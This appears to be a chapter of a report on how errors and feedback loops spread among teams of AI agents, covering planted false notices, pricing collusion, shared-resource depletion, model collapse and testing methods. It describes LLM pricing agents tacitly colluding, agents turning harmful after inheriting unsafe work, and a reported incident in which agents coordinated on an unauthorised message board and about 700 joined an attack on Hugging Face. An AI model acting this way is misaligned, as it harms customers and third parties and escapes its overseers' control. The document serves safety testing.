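*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents, using teams of three or four. The researchers inserted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's instructions, then counted the agents whose output relied on it. In five frameworks the notice reached every agent in every run, and in the sixth, LangChain, it reached 89% of agents on average. Some of the teams in which it reached every agent included a reviewer, but a reviewer can't check such a notice without an independent record of where the data are kept.

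Xie and colleagues also sent false claims as ordinary messages. Claims stated plainly rarely reached the team's final product, although they did in 47% of one framework's runs on mathematics problems. Claims made to look official or urgent reached it in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the range was 32% to 52%. Correcting an error later meant undoing more contaminated work, on average one round at the second step and almost four at the sixth.

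Their countermeasure is software that intercepts messages between agents and splits them into single claims. It lets through claims that agree with its record of confirmed facts and sends back those that contradict that record. Depending on the setting, it labels the remaining claims as uncertain or investigates them. In tests on three of the frameworks, 89% to 94% of runs kept the false claim out of the final product, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own work. The strictest setting took more than twice as long as self-review for each good result and processed about 4.5 times as much text.

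Two other safeguards in the comparison kept the false claim out of 76% and 79% of final products, but only 16% and 11% of their runs produced anything both clean and usable, because they often stopped the work along with the error. Detecting errors without blocking them barely helped. When the researchers turned off blocking, 3% of runs ended clean, against 2% with no protection. The full version also had a knowledge base that the researchers built for the tests, so a firm with patchy records should expect worse results.

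*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that models' own errors shrank as successive agents revised an answer. The experiments ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics that included photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. The first agent answered a question, and each later agent revised the answer after seeing the question and all earlier versions. An automatic score for unsupported content fell to 0.84 of its starting value in the two-agent chains and to 0.64 in the three-agent chains.

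Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35% of them and reduced the error in another 19%, while 21% stayed wrong and 7% got worse. Agents also deleted 11% of claims and introduced errors into some that had been correct. Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769, even though later answers contained fewer fabricated claims.

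The chains probably helped less than the main figures suggest, because each model seems to have kept the same position throughout. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for all first agents, and Llama-3-70B's is identical to the average for all third agents. Llama had the lowest score of the three models, so part of the fall may reflect a more careful model at the end. In tests of other orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it came last of three, compared with 0.42 when it came first. The score therefore fell to about 0.8 of its starting value, which is a fairer estimate of what two earlier agents contribute.

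The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Xie and colleagues' notice concerned where a team should get its data, which a model could not have learned in training, and was given as an instruction. Jamshidi and colleagues' errors concerned well-documented subjects and appeared in a draft that the next agent was supposed to improve. Authority seems to account for much of the difference, because the plainly worded messages mostly failed in the same frameworks where the planted instruction had succeeded.

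The studies also measured different things. Xie and colleagues followed one claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues' main score averages over many. A chain can improve its average score and still pass on an important error. In the three-agent chains, about 34% of the tracked claims were as wrong as before or worse after the first handoff, and the rate at the second handoff was about 24%. If the two steps were independent, around 8% of the claims would fail to improve at either step.

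The insurer would therefore learn most from planting errors in information its agents cannot check, such as internal codes, payment limits and account details. A test using mistakes about history or biology would probably make the system look much safer than it is.

### How the layout changes the result

Where an error starts can matter as much as its content. Xie and colleagues compared LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks in which a coordinator passes work to the other agents. An error planted in the coordinator reached every agent in both frameworks. An error planted in a worker reached only 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI, because it had to get past the coordinator first.

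In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in much larger groups. They simulated up to 100,000 agents without calling a model for each choice, using records of how four older language models, including GPT-4o, choose between two words after seeing the results of their last five encounters. Pairs of agents scored points for choosing the same word, and most populations eventually settled on one.

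The researchers then replaced some agents with ones that always used the other word, and looked for the smallest share that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. In the most uneven network, with 10,000 agents, a few of them very well connected, the median share was 3% if the replacements had the most connections, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest connections. For most of the models, the convention was easier to overturn in these networks than in a population where any two agents could meet. A test that lets all agents talk freely may therefore make a system look more robust than it is.

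In this game, unlike with a false notice, an agent changes its word only after repeated encounters. One stubborn agent among 10,000 would almost certainly fail to change the others' word, but 300 in the right places could succeed. A test that planted a single error would measure a reproduction number near zero and give no warning. Yet if 300 well-connected agents shared a model, one faulty update could create the whole 3% overnight. The insurer should therefore also plant the same error in several agents at the same time.

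The ranking of positions is more likely than the percentages to carry over to real systems, because choosing between two words has little in common with approving a claim. Passaro and colleagues also found that the sparsest networks took up to twelve times as long to agree. Removing connections can therefore delay the spread even where it does not stop it.

### When a cascade can take off

The insurer's reproduction number of 1.5 means that a cascade can grow, but it doesn't measure how far. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives a standard answer from epidemiology. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They assume a large fleet of similar agents connected at random. The effective contact rate, *b*, is the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of adoption.

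Let *S* be the share of agents that a large cascade eventually affects. An average agent then receives the error successfully *bS* times. If these transmissions arrive independently, the chance of receiving none is e^(−*bS*). The agents that receive none are the unaffected share, 1 − *S*, so:

*S* = 1 − e^(−*bS*)

Zero always solves this equation. A second solution appears only when *b* is above 1, and it rises steeply:

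| Effective contact rate, *b* | Share affected by a large cascade |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Close to zero |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

At *R* = 1.5, a large cascade would reach about 117 of the insurer's 200 agents. In this model, *S* is also the chance that one failure at a random agent sets off such a cascade, so 42% of failures would die out early. The simpler formula 1/*R*, used earlier for outbreaks of disease, puts that share at 67% because it assumes that agents vary more in how many failures they cause, which makes a failure more likely to die out by chance.

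Suppose the insurer finds that three of the six agents that receive each output do not need it. Removing them as recipients cuts the number to 3 × 0.25, or 0.75, and a failure then reaches four agents on average, including the first. At this chance of adoption, having fewer than four contacts would bring the number under 1. The insurer could get the same result by keeping all six contacts and adding a check that halves the chance of adoption.

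It could also divide the fleet into ten groups that cannot exchange messages. If *b* stayed at 1.5 within each group, a single cascade would reach at most about 6% of the fleet, or 12 agents. Nagaraj and Lee warn that this limit holds only if the failure starts in one place. An attacker who gets into all ten groups, or a faulty model that all ten use, can cause as much damage as if the fleet were undivided.

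In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a fault may spread through technical connections or through one agent persuading another, and under certain conditions the two rates add up. If a security team finds a rate of 0.6 for technical connections and another team finds 0.6 for persuasion, both may report that the fleet is safe because each rate is below 1, even though the combined rate under those conditions is 1.2.

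All of this treats the agents as alike, which the experiments with coordinators show to be risky. Suppose that 20 of the insurer's agents are coordinators and 180 are workers. Each coordinator instructs nine workers, half of which adopt an error, and sends its notes to two other coordinators, which adopt an error 20% of the time. Each worker reports to one coordinator, responsible for the next stage of the claim, which also adopts an error 20% of the time. The average numbers of further failures are:

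| Where the failure starts | Failures caused in coordinators | Failures caused in workers |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Worker | 0.2 | 0 |

As with the agents and servers earlier, the number to watch is the table's largest eigenvalue. For a table with *p* and *q* in the first row and *r* and *s* in the second, it is:

½ × [*p* + *s* + √((*p* − *s*)² + 4*qr*)]

Here it is 1.17, so a cascade can grow. A plain average over all 200 agents would be 0.67, because most agents are workers, which cause few failures. Someone relying on that average would wrongly conclude that every cascade dies out.

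If coordinators stop reading one another's notes, the 0.4 becomes zero and the eigenvalue falls to √(4.5 × 0.2), or 0.95, just below 1. In a large fleet built this way, an error in one coordinator would still lead to 55 failures on average. A check that halved the chance of a coordinator adopting a worker's error would lower the eigenvalue to 0.67 and the average to 10.

Thresholds of this kind suit large fleets but can mislead in small teams. Xie and colleagues propose that an error grows at first if *βρ* is greater than *δ*, where *β* is the chance of adoption per contact in each round, *ρ* is the largest eigenvalue of a table of who reads whom, and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop the error. In a one-way chain, nothing returns to an earlier agent, so *ρ* is zero and the formula predicts no growth. Yet when the researchers sent a meaningless codeword down a chain of five agents, it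 reached about 92% of them, because each handoff nearly always succeeded and the chain ended before the codeword could die out. The researchers call the formula a heuristic, and a team of five would do better to count its failures directly.

### When two models make the same mistake

Reducing contacts between agents does not prevent errors that they make independently for the same reason. A common safeguard is to ask a second model and investigate only when the two disagree. How well this works depends on how often both models are wrong and, when they are, how often they give the same wrong answer. As noted earlier, Kim and colleagues found that models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

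Suppose the insurer has two models assign each of 10,000 claims to one of several categories, and each model gets 1,000 wrong. The table compares errors that coincide only by chance with a case in which the second model fails on 40% of the claims that the first gets wrong. (The 40% is invented, because Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only cases where both models have already erred.)

| | Errors coincide by chance | Errors coincide more often |
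|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 100 | 400 |
| Same wrong answer, so nobody investigates | 60 | 240 |
| Disagreements for staff to investigate | 1,840 | 1,360 |

The second model is still worth having, since without it all 1,000 of the first model's errors would get through. But when the models' mistakes overlap, four times as many errors get through and disagreements fall by about a quarter. A manager who saw only the disagreements might conclude that the models were improving.

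The check is even weaker for yes-or-no questions. If the models decide only whether a claim is valid, two wrong answers are always the same, so the check would miss all 400 shared errors. Asking both models for the amount payable and the reason would make mistakes more likely to show up as disagreements.

To measure the overlap, the insurer needs cases with known answers. For a team of fraud-detection agents, Reid and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same transactions, including types of fraud that are new to them. If the agents disagree about familiar frauds but all confidently miss the new ones, they probably share a blind spot. Automatic measures of how similar the answers are can help, but they may count different wording as different reasoning.

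Agents may also agree because they have seen one another's answers. Testers can check for this by asking an agent a question without showing it any other answers, then asking again with invented wrong answers attributed to other agents. The share of correct answers it abandons directly measures conformity. Changing the order in which agents respond can show whether the first agent to respond has too much influence. If it does, the insurer should collect both models' answers before either sees the other's.

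Nagaraj and Lee divide each agent's losses into an independent part and a part caused by a shock to everything that shares a model. They show that as the fleet grows, the independent losses average out but the shared ones do not. Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring each month and costs $10,000 per agent. Whether the fleet has 50 agents or 50,000, the long-run average cost is $100 per agent per month, but the average over the worst 5% of months is $2,000 per agent.

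Using a different model for every agent would remove that shared shock, but in Nagaraj and Lee's theory some joint risk remains. If agents rely more on one another when conditions are bad, their losses rise and fall together even if they share no model, prompt or tool. This is a mathematical result with illustrative numbers, and the paper does not measure whether real agents behave this way. The insurer could find out cheaply by running the conformity test under both normal and heavy workloads.

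### Could the spread become catastrophic?

Those who expect the worst can point to speed, identical copies and the places where agents will work. A cascade with a reproduction number of 1.5 takes about 28 steps to grow 100,000-fold. At ten seconds a step, that is less than five minutes, too fast for a committee or even most on-call engineers to respond. Reid and colleagues expect banks, energy companies, hospitals and government departments to run large groups of agents. They add that standardising on one well-tested model looks cautious but can turn any flaw in it into a failure everywhere.

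Agents may spread harmful behavior as well as factual errors. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that agents took harmful actions in at most 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases after inheriting another agent's unsafe work. Other researchers have shown in controlled settings that malicious instructions can spread from agent to agent on their own.

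In at least one large real incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately coordinated through an unauthorised message board. According to the investigation that Wu and colleagues cite, about 1,200 agents took part in the board and about 700 took part in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nobody has established how so many agents found the same board. They may have told one another about it, or found it independently because they had similar tasks and information. Only in the first case would the gathering itself be a cascade, although the agents clearly influenced one another afterwards.

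The experiments are much smaller than the disasters they might warn of. Xie and colleagues used teams of three or four agents and wrote the error into an agent's instructions themselves. Wu and colleagues gave agents the unsafe work directly and say they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade. Passaro and colleagues simulated large populations, but the agents only chose between words. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, errors arose naturally, and later agents reduced them.

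People also interrupt many real chains, as at the firms described earlier, where staff could check much of the agents' work. This protection may weaken as agents improve. Reid and colleagues warn that people tend to trust a system that is usually right, and that staff who no longer do a task themselves get worse at spotting mistakes in it.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention, not monitoring, can reduce the risk of irreversible harm. This conclusion follows largely from their assumption that no review can catch the harmful action before it is complete. The assumption is reasonable for a payment that clears in a second, but much less so for one that waits an hour for approval. Delaying irreversible actions would therefore address part of the danger they describe.

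There are strong reasons to expect many agents to fail at once because they share a model or supplier, and the Cloudflare outage shows how far such a failure can reach through ordinary software. There is a much weaker case for expecting an ordinary error to spread by itself from one organisation to the next until it becomes a catastrophe, because none of these studies measured a reproduction number between organisations. A hospital or power company that can afford only a few tests should probably start by making every agent that uses its main model fail at once, to see whether its staff can keep the service running.

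## Testing for feedback through markets, shared resources and data

Agents can form a feedback loop without reading one another's output, by responding to prices, queues, stock levels or datasets that other agents have changed. Planting an error in one agent's output will not reveal such a loop. To find it, testers can simulate the environment, fill it with copies of the agents, apply a small shock, and measure whether the effect dies out, oscillates or grows. They also have to check where the system settles, because experiments on pricing agents have mostly found prices that are stable but too high, which a shock test alone would not flag. The clearest evidence of disturbances that grow comes from experiments with shared resources.

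### How a delay turns correction into oscillation

In an invented example, 1,000 shopping agents buy cleaning supplies from two sellers, 500 from each. All the agents look for the lowest price, but they differ in how large a saving they need before they switch, so each dollar of difference moves 40 of them to the cheaper seller. Each seller raises its price by $1 for every 100 customers above its usual 500 and lowers it by $1 for every 100 below.

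If one seller's price accidentally rises by $1, that seller loses 40 customers and its rival gains 40. The first seller then cuts its price by $0.40 and the rival raises its price by $0.40, so the gap between their prices shrinks to $0.20. This assumes the agents see current prices, but many may rely on a saved copy or a comparison site that updates late. The table shows how the gap changes when the agents see out-of-date prices. A minus sign means the rival now charges more.

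| Round | Current prices | Prices one round old | Prices two rounds old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 | $0.04 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $0.01 | −$0.60 | $0.20 |
| 4 | $0.00 | −$0.76 | −$0.60 |
| 5 | $0.00 | −$0.28 | −$1.40 |
| 6 | $0.00 | $0.33 | −$1.56 |
| 7 | $0.00 | $0.55 | −$1.08 |
| 8 | $0.00 | $0.29 | $0.04 |
| 9 | $0.00 | −$0.15 | $1.29 |
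| 10 | $0.00 | −$0.38 | $2.15 |

When agents see old prices, they keep leaving the more expensive seller after it has become the cheaper one, so the correction overshoots. The resulting swings fade if prices are one round old, but if prices are two rounds old, they grow until nearly all the agents switch together. Whether swings grow also depends on how many agents respond to a price gap. They grow if a $1 gap moves more than 100 agents when prices are current, more than 50 when prices are one round old, and more than about 31 when prices are two rounds old.

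Testing the parts separately would miss these swings, because a shopping agent that picks the lower of two prices is working correctly, and so is a seller's program that raises the price when demand is high. A joint test with too few shopping agents would miss them too. With 500 agents in the same market, a $1 price gap would move only 20 of them, and the swings would fade even with prices two rounds old. The swings start to grow at about 770 agents.

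Running hundreds of language-model agents for hundreds of rounds is expensive. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which each model writes its strategy once as a program and the simulation runs the programs. But a fixed program cannot revise its strategy partway through, as a live agent might, so testers should check some of the results with live agents.

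### Running a shock test

A test for this kind of loop has six steps:

1. Build a simulation in which prices, stock or queues respond to the agents, with the same delays as in real use.
2. Add as many copies of the agents as the real environment will hold, and some different agents that other firms might run.
3. Let the simulation settle and save its state.
4. Restart it from that state many times, half the time with a small shock, such as a 1% price rise.
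5. Subtract the average of the undisturbed runs from the average of the disturbed ones, round by round. The difference will shrink, swing or grow.
6. Compare the level at which the undisturbed runs settle with a benchmark from outside the loop, such as the competitive price or the true demand.

Without the undisturbed restarts, testers could mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the shock. It also helps to try several sizes of shock, because a price change of a few cents may be too small for any agent to react to, while a large one may hit a price limit that hides the growth.

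Testers often leave out the last step, comparing the agents' use of a resource with a benchmark. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) shows how to do this for a shared energy supply. It calculates what a single planner would do, which establishes whether sustainable use was still possible, and compares the agents' use with that plan. Without such a benchmark, a tester cannot tell whether the agents managed the resource badly or whether nobody could have managed it well.

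### Pricing agents and stable high prices

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where automatic pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that stations' margins rose after they adopted the software, but only if they had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. In a summary under the same title, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the average rise at about 15%. In small markets where every station had adopted the software, margins rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none had.

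The researchers could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more price changes a day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations qualified. Because adopters might differ from other stations, the researchers used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted the software to isolate its effect. The study does not establish whether competitors were using the same program, and Clark and Ershov recommend that regulators take a census to find out.

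These results concern stable high prices, not amplification. Clark and Ershov report that after all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise. A station gains little from a price cut that its rivals match within minutes, so it has little reason to make one.

Language models can reach high prices without any training on the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profit, and its own notes from the previous round. It was told to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should cooperate with its rival. The agents could not exchange messages.

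In this simulated market, each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, is 1.47. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, is 1.92. In 21 runs with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. The firms earned only about 43% of the possible extra profit, so customers lost more than the firms' profits would suggest.

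Fish and colleagues also found that small differences in wording changed the outcome. GPT-4 agents set higher prices when reminded not to undermine profitability than when reminded that lower prices usually sell more, though the second group still averaged about 1.69. Telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones should, in theory, weaken their reason to keep prices high, but the average stayed at about 1.69. A regulator who read the instructions without running the agents could easily predict the wrong result.

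To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers reset finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the simulation again. The agent then set higher prices. Step 4 of the shock test likewise requires rewinding a run and changing one thing. In the original runs, agents tended to cut their prices after a rival did, and this response faded over several rounds, so a shock to this market would probably die out and the price would return to its high level.

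Other models may behave differently. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The wording had the same effect, but prices were lower. With the reminder about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% above the monopoly price. With the reminder about lower prices, the average price was below the competitive price.

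Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but did not bring them all down to the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding an active third seller that behaved at random lowered prices most. The experiments together cost roughly $100 in model fees, so cost should not keep a firm from testing its pricing agent.

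Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish rivals' price cuts to keep prices high. Their own findings show that such a test could easily miss a harmful program, because the program might do nothing objectionable when it runs alone or against one rival that doesn't use similar software. The test would have to include a market in which every seller uses such software.

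There is much less evidence about price shocks that grow. The booksellers' spiral and the 2010 flash crash both came from programs much simpler than today's agents. Darius and colleagues treat herding with volatile prices and tacit collusion as separate patterns in their scenario of AI agents trading electricity, but a scenario cannot establish how likely either is. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation in which buyers' and sellers' agents search, negotiate and pay, would be a good place to test whether price shocks grow. It was built to study welfare, manipulation and bias, but other researchers could add a shock test with delayed prices.

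### Shared resources that agents use up

GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, is the best-known test of whether language-model agents can share a resource without destroying it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts five agents beside a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see one another's choices and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios, about grazing land and river pollution, use the same mathematics.

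The five agents can catch 10 tons each indefinitely if the lake starts the month full. If it starts one ton short, at 99 tons, and they do not adjust, they leave 49 tons, which double to 98, so the shortage grows to two tons. It then doubles every month (4, 8, 16, 32, 64), and in the seventh month the agents empty the lake. The loop gain is 2 because the remaining fish double each month while the catches stay fixed. If the agents took half of whatever was in the lake, the shortage would stay at one ton, and if they took less than half, it would shrink. Asking one agent whether 10 tons is a reasonable catch would not reveal this feedback.

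In the original experiments, the best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs across the three scenarios. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did, and most of those used up the resource in the first month or two. The agents can talk only after their first catch, so if they take too much at the start, little of the resource is left to negotiate over.

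Piatti and colleagues also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a sustainable catch, then applied a shock by adding a fifth agent told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. With five runs in each of three scenarios, that is a fall from eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. But the average agent's total catch also fell by almost half, so the newcomer probably harmed the group. In some runs, the others persuaded it to take less.

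Later studies found higher survival rates, though their conditions differed:

| Study | Agents and setting | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | GPT-4o, three scenarios | 53.3% |
| Curvo and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3, fishery only | 100% for each |
| Rehm | Eight newer models, fishery with a minimum catch to survive | 72.5% on average |
| Rehm | The same models, while the lake shrinks | 20% on average |

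*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) retested eight of the original models, but ran each only three times and only in the fishery, the easiest scenario. All eight passed or failed as they had before. The study also tested mixed groups. Those with four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent always survived, even though the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived, and with three, the fishery collapsed in the first month. A firm that tested its agent only among copies of itself would not learn how many less careful agents it could tolerate.

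Model size no longer reliably predicts which models will sustain the shared resource. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that some recent small models can do so, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 small enough to run on modest hardware. They also examined a prompt from the original study that asks agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. The prompt helped mostly because it tells agents the largest catch that the lake can sustain. This is encouraging for operators, because giving agents a catch limit is easier than giving them a moral outlook.

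*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needs seven tons a round to stay in the game, so the results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Results averaged 72.5% but ranged from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for three of the models. GPT-5.4 Mini lasted all 12 rounds in every run when the lake could hold 100 tons, so a test under stable conditions would have given it a perfect score. But when the capacity gradually fell to 65 tons, every run ended in round 8, and when it fell to 56, every run ended in round 7.

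Even a shrunken lake could have lasted all 12 rounds. At 56 tons, it could not feed all five agents from fishing alone, but it could feed four indefinitely. At 65 tons, it could supply just enough for all five over 12 rounds if they saved some of the early surplus. Rehm also let agents write and vote on binding rules. When fish were plentiful, this raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, although the evidence is weak after correcting for the number of comparisons. The rules made little difference when fish were scarce.

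Other experiments study agents that compete for limited capacity, which is closer to what happens when firms share a computing service. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents coordinate no better than people or simple rules. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) is weak evidence about current models because its seven agents ran on GPT-2 and similarly tiny models.

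In at least one real case, mentioned in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, AI companies' programs for collecting training data took down some small code-hosting sites. Together they sent so many requests that the traffic resembled an attack, although nobody had intended one. A company that tested only its own program's request rate might have seen no problem, but it could have found the danger by running extra copies to represent its competitors' programs.

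### Models trained on earlier models' output

A model that learns from an earlier model's output is part of a loop even if the two never run at the same time. The simplest example uses a bell curve in place of a language model. Each round draws *n* values from the current curve and fits a new curve to them, which the next round then draws from. On average, each fit multiplies the variance, a measure of how spread out the values are, by (1 − 1/*n*). The variance shrinks because the fit measures distances from the sample's own average, which is closer to the sampled values than the centre of the curve they came from is.

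With *n* = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations. In a typical run it halves sooner, in about 35, because a few runs in which the variance grows raise the average. With 10,000 values per generation, the expected variance takes about 6,900 generations to halve. Rare values disappear first because a small sample often contains none of them, so the next generation cannot learn them.

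*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reported a similar decline, which it called *model collapse*, in a small language model repeatedly retrained on its predecessor's text. The decline was much milder when each round kept 10% of the original data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error then stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow. The bell curve behaves the same way. If every generation fits all the values so far, including the original 100, each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The *k*th fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100*k*²), so the total expected loss of variance never exceeds about 1.6%.

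Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found, again in a simplified mathematical setting, that even one machine-made example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) counts eight definitions of collapse in the research and argues that the most alarming scenarios rest on unrealistic assumptions. These findings can all be true, because a model's error may stay below a limit yet never fall as low as it would have with better data.

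Training models on their own output is probably more dangerous in small private loops than across the whole internet, where public fears concentrate but plenty of older text survives. A firm that retrains a support model every month on only the previous month's answers replaces its data instead of adding to it, and its sample is small. It could test this policy by retraining a cheap model the same way for ten generations and counting how many rare kinds of request the last one still handles correctly.

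### The retailer's stock loop in numbers

The retailer's purchasing agent is in a similar position, because its orders limit the sales it learns from. Suppose it orders 100 units of a product and then always sets the next order equal to recorded sales. Sales fall below the order when demand is low, but can't exceed it when demand is high because stock runs out. Average sales are therefore lower than the order, say 95% of it. If that ratio holds, orders halve in about 14 rounds (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), or about 12 weeks at six days a round.

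Revenue managers call a closely related problem the *spiral-down effect*. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses airlines that use past high-fare sales to decide how many seats to hold for high fares. If an airline holds too few, some customers who would have paid more buy cheap seats. Recorded high-fare sales fall, so the airline holds even fewer. The retailer loses sales to empty shelves rather than cheaper tickets, but in both cases one decision distorts the data used for the next. The paper also identifies the conditions under which the spiral occurs, so it is not inevitable.

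The retailer's ratio stays at 95% only if demand falls along with orders, for example because customers who find empty shelves stop coming back. If the distribution of demand stays the same, each order equals the lowest demand so far, because sales can never exceed the previous order. As orders fall, demand drops below them less often, so the decline slows. The table compares the two cases, assuming that demand starts at an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 12.5 and that unsold units do not carry over.

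| Round | Average order if demand falls with it | Average order if demand stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 77 | 85 |
| 14 | 49 | 79 |
| 100 | Less than 1 | 69 |

The figure of 14 rounds is therefore a bad case, not a forecast. Even in the milder case, the retailer would lose about a fifth of its orders within three months, though no program was faulty.

This loop would pass a shock test that skipped the last step. Suppose the testers start one run with an order of 100 and another with 90. With the constant ratio, the difference shrinks from 10 units to 9.5 in the next round and to about 5 after 14 rounds. The shock appears to die out, but both orders are falling toward zero. The testers would notice the fall only by comparing the orders with true demand, which they know because they wrote the simulation.

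Under the rule from the earlier hazard analysis, the agent should not count days without stock as days without demand. To follow it, the agent needs to know how much to increase its order after a sell-out. With steady demand, half of the initial orders sell out, and sales in the other half average 90. If the agent orders 10% more than it sold after each sell-out, the next order averages (110 + 90)/2, or 100, so the decline stops. With a 5% increase, orders would fall to about 95, where sell-outs become frequent enough to prevent a further decline. Either increase would be a large improvement, and the retailer can try both in the simulation before changing the live agent.

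The pricing agent is harder to test because the retailer does not know how rivals' programs respond. The testers could run the simulation with rivals that ignore a price change, follow half of it or follow all of it, and then with rivals that use copies of the retailer's own agent. If prices keep climbing in any of these runs, the retailer could simply add a maximum price, since the map shows that the agent has only a minimum.

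### Why test results go out of date

Test results depend on a simulation built from past data, but the agents will change the environment once they are in use, and customers, suppliers and competitors may then act differently. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection to economic forecasting in 1976. He argued that a pattern estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt to the policy. A model of the retailer's customers built from its sales records has this weakness even before the agents are in use, because the records do not include what people would have bought if a shelf had not been empty.

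An agent's test results can stop applying when those it interacts with change, even if the agent stays the same. A German petrol station that tested its pricing software in 2017 against a rival without any would have seen no rise in margins, but that result would have stopped applying once the rival adopted the software too. Fish and colleagues found a comparable effect in the laboratory, where an agent with the reminder about profitability charged less when its competitor had the reminder about lower prices than when both had the profitability reminder.

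Growth in the number of agents can have the same result. In the market with two sellers and prices two rounds old, a test with 500 shopping agents would correctly show that swings fade. If the number of agents then grew by 5% a month, it would pass 770 in about nine months, and the swings would start to grow even though the code had not changed.

Testers can deal with some of this by recording the range of conditions in which a result holds. For the shopping agents, the record might read "stable up to 770 agents with prices no more than two rounds old". A firm that measures the number of agents and the age of prices can then repeat the test when either goes outside that range, which is more useful than testing on a fixed annual date. It should also repeat the test when a supplier changes the model or a competitor starts to respond to prices much faster.

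The firm also needs some new data that its agents have not shaped. Each month, the retailer could choose 2% of its products at random and order more of them than it expects to sell, so that their sales reveal the full demand. It would have to store the extra stock and mark down a few items, but it would gain something like the original data that keeps a chain of models from collapsing.

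## Monitoring interactions in operation

Tests cover a limited range of conditions, so an organisation also needs to notice when a live system starts to loop or cascade. This requires records that connect one system's output to the next system's input, and a few indicators calculated from those records. Current tracing standards make it possible to follow one task through several agents, but usually not to trace influence that passes through a shared file, a dataset or a market. Statistical methods fill part of that gap, although researchers have disputed the estimates that the best-known method produces for financial markets. Fast loops leave people too little time to respond, so some indicators have to trigger a limit automatically.

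### What the records must contain

A *trace* connects the records of one task across several systems. The first system creates a random identifier and sends it with each request. Every system that handles the request records this identifier, a number for its own step, and the number of the step that called it. These numbers link the records into a tree that starts at the original request.

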